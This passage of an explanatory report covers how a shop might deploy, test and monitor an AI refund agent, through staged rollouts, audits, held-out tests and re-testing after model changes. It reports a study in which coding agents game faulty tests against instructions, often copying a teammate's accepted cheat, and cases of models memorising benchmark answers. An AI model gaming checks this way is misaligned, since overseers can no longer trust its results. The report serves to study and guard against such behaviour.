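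The shop could run into the same measurement problem. Suppose 80 of its 2,000 monthly refund decisions are wrong and it learns of a quarter of them, so it records 20 errors. It then improves the agent and starts auditing the agent's decisions. The number of wrong decisions falls to 40 a month, but the shop now finds three-quarters of them and records 30. Recorded errors have risen by 50% even though actual errors have halved. To measure the improvement, the shop has to audit a random sample in the same way before and after the change.

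### Staged rollout

Software teams release in stages mainly because some faults get past every check before release. Google installs a new server program on a few machines in one data centre, called canaries, and watches them for a set period. It then extends the release to the whole data centre and finally to the rest of the world. If the canaries crash or malfunction, Google's tools automatically restore the old version.

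The security company CrowdStrike skipped these stages on 19 July 2024, when it sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. The update was a data file that helped CrowdStrike's software recognise attacks. It relied on 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20 and crashed Windows when it tried to read the missing one.

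The file had passed CrowdStrike's automated check because the check was faulty. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because none of them depended on the 21st value. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start normally and needed manual repair.

CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of the program itself but sent data files of this kind to everyone at once. It has since started releasing those files in stages too. The shop could easily make the same mistake by testing each new version of its agent on a few emails but applying changes to the refund policy page to all emails at once. The agent follows that page, so an error there can cause as many wrong refunds as an error in the code.

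A canary would have exposed CrowdStrike's fault within minutes, because the affected computers visibly crashed. An agent's faults may affect only a few cases and look like normal work. Suppose the shop sends the refund agent 10% of its emails, or 200 a month, and an employee checks every decision:

| Share of emails the fault affects | Emails needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
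| All | 1 | Less than a day |
| 10% | 29 | 4 to 5 days |
| 1% | 299 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15 months |

A week without problems is weak evidence that an agent has no rare faults. Staged release is most useful when problems are reported late. If customers take two weeks to complain about a wrongly refused refund, the agent will have handled about 1,000 emails by then at full volume, but only about 100 at a tenth of that volume.

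### Utah's prescribing pilot

A company can also reduce human oversight in stages. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm it can do. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400 patients, and then checks a weekly sample.

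If the physician finds nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a faulty decision before the physician reviewed it. After 500 clean cases, the bound falls to 0.6%.

These bounds apply only to errors that the physician can recognise at the time. A skin reaction may take weeks to appear. If the first 100 patients sign up within a few days, the approval stage could end before any of them reports one. A gate based on the number of patients therefore also needs a minimum period, like the one Google uses for watching its canary releases.

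It also needs a limit on corrections. If the physician corrects two of the first 100 prescriptions, the upper bound rises to about 6%, and the pilot should arguably stay in the approval stage longer.

The weekly sample has to detect later changes, such as a faulty update to the AI, and a larger sample is likely to detect them sooner. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 5%. A weekly sample of 20 cases has a 64% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. If the rate rises only to 1%, the chances are 18% and 45%. Returning to full approval after each significant update would protect patients better than relying on the weekly sample.

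## How checklists get gamed and go out of date

A team can pass a checklist without meeting its criteria. This is easiest when the people who want the launch also choose the assessor, the evidence, the scope and the test. An agent that met every criterion at launch can also stop meeting them later, even if the company hasn't changed it.

### Choosing a lenient assessor

In 2026, an anonymous author accused the start-up Delve of giving its clients lenient assessments. Delve sells software that prepares companies for security audits such as SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls and writes a report that the company can show its customers. Delve's clients have included Bland, which makes AI agents for phone calls, and 11x, which makes them for sales.

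The author, DeepDelver, in *Delve*, published the allegations on 18 March and claims to work for a former client. Sherry, in *The Delve Scandal*, reports the main points for the magazine Inc., and Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* answers them:

| Allegation | Delve's reply |
|---|---|
| Leaked reports on different clients used identical wording, even about how well a control worked | Clients adopt the same standard controls, so some overlap is normal |
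| Delve fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests | It provides templates, which clients have to review and finish themselves |
| Audit firms approved reports without proper checks | Clients can pick any auditor, and independent, licensed auditors test the controls |

Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later conceded part of the criticism in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company grew quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He announced that Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and offering customers free repeat audits. He also accused the anonymous critic of buying Delve's service under false pretences, stealing internal data and running a smear campaign. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused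 of fraud* (2026).

These remain allegations. Neither Sherry nor The Tech reports a finding by a court or regulator, and both rely heavily on the anonymous post. Kaushik had confirmed a leak to clients in December, so the dispute is mainly about what the leaked reports prove. Delve's removal of audit firms suggests that it found some of them inadequate, but Kaushik doesn't name them or explain what they did wrong.

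Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes May 2026 guidance on how accountants can look for lenient audits when they review other firms' work. If an audit firm finishes suspiciously fast, the reviewer should compare several of its audits, often about five, because one file is often not enough. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are a sign that the firm did not adapt its work to each client. The guidance doesn't mention Delve, but standard controls would not explain identical sample sizes.

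IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that a company that relies on a bad report may be liable itself. The shop could let its finance department, which bears the losses, choose the tester for the refund agent. It should ask for the raw results and test dates as well as the verdict. Independent testing is expensive for a small company. If three testers spend two days each on hostile emails at $800 a day, the shop pays $4,800, which is 60% of what it used to spend on refund emails in a month.

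### Writing a policy instead of building the control

Wispr Flow, another Delve client, audited itself after the allegations. Sherry reports that its chief technology officer said the company had found gaps "between policy and implementation". He gave no details, and a company with a strict auditor can have such gaps too.

For the refund agent, the shop's policy is that an employee approves every refund above $100. The control that enforces this policy is a payment system that rejects a $150 refund without an approval. The shop could check off "has an approval process" with only the policy in place.

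Reviewers can counter this by asking for evidence from runs. A reviewer requests the $150 refund in the staging environment and checks whether the payment provider's test account shows a payment. This takes a few minutes if the shop already has a staging environment, but building one takes much more work. The reviewer should choose the cases and watch the run, because a team can edit a log or submit a log from another version. Naik and colleagues likewise check the integrity of a developer's own runs before giving credit for them.

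Repeating every test would double the work, so a reviewer can re-check a random selection. Suppose the developers report that the agent meets 40 criteria, but four of those reports are false. A random selection of five criteria has a 43% chance of including at least one false report, and a selection of ten has a 70% chance. The reviewer should make the selection only after the developers have submitted their evidence, so that they can't prepare just the items they expect to be checked.

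### Declaring a narrower scope

A team can also avoid a strict criterion by describing the agent so that the criterion doesn't apply. OWASP's draft chapter on agents allows this by letting each organisation define which actions are high-risk. The shop could register its agent as a tool that "drafts replies and prepares refunds", even though the agent also pays the refunds.

There are no clear public cases of teams doing this deliberately with an agent, but that is weak evidence that it is rare, since outsiders seldom see how a company decided on the scope. The countermeasure takes little work, because the reviewer can take the scope from the live list of permissions that the earlier access test already requires. For example, if the agent's account can issue a payment, the criteria for payments apply.

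Tests can also be too narrow. Developers usually test one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much this difference can matter.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input.

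When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, into teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Testing agents only on their own would have missed nearly all of this cheating.

Catching cheats partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from an honest agent in the team's chat helped more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

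The size of the effect depends on the model. When the record contained an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. About 80% of the 20,111 agents in Vaid's experiments ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often such cheating starts in a company's own team of agents.

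It is unclear whether agents also copy skipped refund checks, but the shop can easily test this. Suppose several copies of the refund agent share a file of case notes. A reviewer adds the note "Eligibility lookup timed out, paid anyway, case closed successfully" and then sends 50 emails during a simulated time-out. The agent passes if it pays no refunds without an eligibility check. The shop can skip this test if it only ever runs one copy of the agent and the agent keeps no notes.

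### Tuning to a known test

A pass proves less each time a team reuses the same test. SWE-Bench Pro, a public set of coding tasks from real software projects, is an extreme example. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped it from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded history instead of solving the tasks.

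Developers can tune an agent to its tests without intending to cheat. Suppose the refund agent fails 12 of 200 test emails. Its developers add an instruction for each failure, and the agent then passes all 200. If the new instructions only address details specific to those 12 emails, the agent may still fail about 6% of new ones.

Telling an agent how to pass can also lead it to cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents worked alone, with no cheat to copy, and were told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. They cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents that had an empty record and weren't told this. The shop should therefore keep its pass mark out of the agent's instructions.

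The usual countermeasure is a held-out set of test cases that the developers never see. For the shop, employees who don't work on the agent could write 300 emails, and two of them could each mark the right answer for every email. At the earlier figure of $4 of staff time per email, the marking alone would cost $2,400.

A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Once the developers learn which emails the agent failed and fix those cases, those emails belong in the ordinary test set, and the shop needs new ones for the next release. If the developers learn only that the agent failed, the set lasts longer, but the fault is harder to fix.

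### Waiving items under deadline

If a refund agent's test with hostile emails is unfinished two weeks before Christmas and management wants the agent live for the rush, somebody may sign a waiver. As with narrowed scope, good public cases for agents are lacking, because companies usually keep waivers internal. The closest is Kaushik's admission that Delve fell short as it scaled quickly, though he doesn't mention any waived checks.

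A ban on waivers would be unwise. A team that can't get an exception openly may tick the item anyway, and then nobody knows that the test is missing. A waiver is safer under these conditions:

- Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date signs it.
- Another safeguard replaces the missing test. Here, an employee approves every refund and reads every reply.
- It expires on a fixed date, when the software pauses the agent unless a reviewer has recorded a pass.

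At $1 per approval, two weeks of this safeguard cost the shop about $930, which gives management a reason to finish the test. If the shop waives the same criterion for three releases in a row, it should either drop it or give the team time to meet it.

### Changes in the agent

Even an honest pass on the checklist goes out of date when the agent changes. The team controls the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, so it can record each change to them. But the model usually runs on a provider's servers, where the provider can change it without changing its name or web address.

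*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how often hosted language models seem to change. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The researchers asked each of 189 hosted models for a single piece of text every hour for more than four months, and looked for shifts in those probabilities beyond normal variation. They found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the 189 models (15%) and seven of the ten providers.

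Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 involved open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A hosting company can compress these models or change how it runs them, which customers might not expect. The figures don't prove that proprietary models are more stable, because that depends on how many of each kind the researchers tracked. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details when asked, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

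A silent change also means that a test report no longer describes the agent in use. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in compliance documents may no longer be the one customers get. Expiry rules don't fully solve this. A level in AgentStripes lapses with the agent's next release, but a change by the provider doesn't produce a new release.

An update can introduce errors even if the new model is better on average. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) discusses "negative flips", cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. If the refund agent passes 285 of 300 test emails with the old model and 291 with the new one, the new model may have fixed 12 failures and introduced six, so the shop should compare the results email by email.

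Detecting a change in a model is getting cheaper, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes methods for customers who can see only the model's answers. But a detector can miss real changes and raise false alarms. If 1% of hourly checks raise a false alarm, the shop gets about seven a month. A signal should therefore trigger a short test first, and a full test only if the short one finds a difference.

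### Changes in the surroundings

The refund agent can get worse without any change to its model or software. Suppose it makes wrong payments on 10% of emails about gifts and 1% of all others. In November, when gifts account for 5% of emails, its overall error rate is about 1.5%. In January, when they account for 40%, the rate is 4.6%, slightly above the 4.4% at which the agent stopped saving money in the earlier example. A test set with November's mix would not reveal the problem unless the error rates for gift emails and other emails were calculated separately.

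Attackers adapt as well. Testing an agent on last year's hostile emails doesn't show how it will handle a trick invented since, and new editions of OWASP's lists reflect such changes only after a delay. Wang and colleagues found that newer models avoid some old mistakes, so the shop can drop old test cases as well as add new ones, which keeps the list short enough to use.

### Changes in the test: SWE-bench Verified

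A test can lose its value while its questions stay the same. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after experts had screened it for flawed problems. It contains 500 problems from real Python projects. A model gets a description of a fault and has to change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons:

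- **Faulty tests.** Engineers audited 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these. One test demanded a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so it rejected other correct solutions.
- **Contamination.** OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, which means they had seen those tasks in training.

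The flaws affect at least 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If no model could solve those 82 without having seen the answers, the highest score possible without contamination would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so a higher score may reflect memorized answers more than skill. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so a score can look plausible even when both problems are present.

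Code can also pass this benchmark without being good enough for a project to accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed code that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of the changes.

The software that runs a test can change too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, now labelled "Flawed", notes a major upgrade to Epoch's set-up in February 2026. A newer model tested after the upgrade may score higher than an older model tested before it without being better.

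Replacing the test did not solve the problem for long. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others covered so little of the task that incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write purpose-built benchmarks. It had already called privately written tasks with trained graders "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

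The shop's test emails are private, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training, but their expected answers can still go out of date. If the shop extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, the answer attached to every email about a 45-day-old order will be wrong, and the agent will lose marks for following the new policy.

### Which changes call for which tests

Few changes affect every criterion. For each change, the table lists which of the refund agent's test results the shop can no longer rely on and which it can keep.

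| Change | Results that no longer count | Results that still count |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or signs that the provider has changed it | Error rate on honest emails; resistance to hostile emails; truthful replies after failed payments | Policy check in code; credential limits; one payment per repeated request |
| Edited instructions | The same as for a new model | The same as for a new model |
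| New version of the refund tool | Policy check; one payment per repeated request; truthful replies after failed payments | Credential limits on the order database |
| Extra tool, or notes shared with other agents | Error rate; resistance to hostile emails; credential limits | Policy check, if all refunds still pass through it |
| New key or wider permissions | Credential limits; search for readable keys; limits on the damage a hostile email can do | Error rate on honest emails |
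| Refund limit raised from $200 to $500 | Policy check; acceptable error rate; threshold for approval | Credential limits; measured error rate for refunds up to $200 |
| New refund policy | Marked answers to the test emails; error rate; eligibility rules | Credential limits; one payment per repeated request |
| New products, or a seasonal change in customers' requests | Overall error rate; error rate for the new cases | All tests of the code and credentials |
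| New kind of attack | Resistance to hostile emails | Error rate on honest emails |
| More refunds per employee to approve | Share of planted errors that employees catch | All tests of the agent itself |

Tests of ordinary code remain valid when the model changes, because the code returns the same result whichever model sends the request. Each rule the shop moves from the agent's instructions into code is therefore one fewer to re-test with a new model.

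The table works only if someone notices the change. The shop could store a digital fingerprint of the agent's instructions, tools and permissions with each test result, and have software pause the agent when its current setup no longer matches. It can also request a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one, as Vaid did with OpenAI's models, and run a detector for model changes. These measures don't detect changes in customers or attacks, so test results that depend on them need an expiry date, perhaps three months after the test.

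### Full re-testing or faster changes

Nobody can reliably predict the side effects of a change, which is the reason to repeat every test after each one. An instruction to keep replies short might lead the agent to skip a step that it used to explain. Under the table, any edit to the instructions requires the same tests as a new model, and those tests would catch the skipped step, but a developer who considers the edit cosmetic may not consult the table.

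The shop can't afford this. A full re-test costs $7,200: $2,400 for 300 new emails and $4,800 for outside testers. If nobody approves its refunds, the agent saves $7,000 a month before the cost of errors, so one full re-test a month would cost more than the agent saves. If the developers edit the instructions twice a week, re-testing would cost more than $60,000 a month. They would probably save up their edits and release them together, which carries the risks of large releases described earlier.

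A cheaper plan is to match the test to the change:

1. **After every change,** software reruns the tests of the code and sends the agent 50 emails from the ordinary test set. The 50 emails have a 92% chance of exposing a fault that affects 5% of cases, but only a 39% chance if it affects 1%.
2. **After a new model, a new tool or a higher limit,** the shop repeats every test that the table lists for that change, with new held-out emails where the error rate no longer counts.
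3. **Every three months,** it runs the full re-test, which also covers small edits whose effects have added up. This costs an average of $2,400 a month.

Under the plan, a rare fault could stay in production for up to three months. The daily cap on refunds limits the cost of such a fault, and a weekly audit of a few random cases may find it sooner. A company whose agent approves medicines or moves large sums should accept less risk and pay for more tests.

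Re-testing doesn't have to hold up a release either. The shop can launch the new version with an employee approving every refund, and drop the approvals once the agent has passed. The employee has to read the replies as well as check the payments. Each approval costs $1, so at about 460 emails a week, a week of testing costs about $460. Each wrong payment costs $80, so if the employee caught every one, the approvals would save money if the new version made wrong payments on more than 1.25% of emails.

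An urgent fix is the hardest case. Suppose customers are sharing a sentence that makes the agent pay invalid claims. Waiting a week for a full re-test would be expensive, but an untested fix could cause new errors. The shop should pause the agent's payments at once, run the short test on the fix, and then restart payments with human approval while the longer tests continue.
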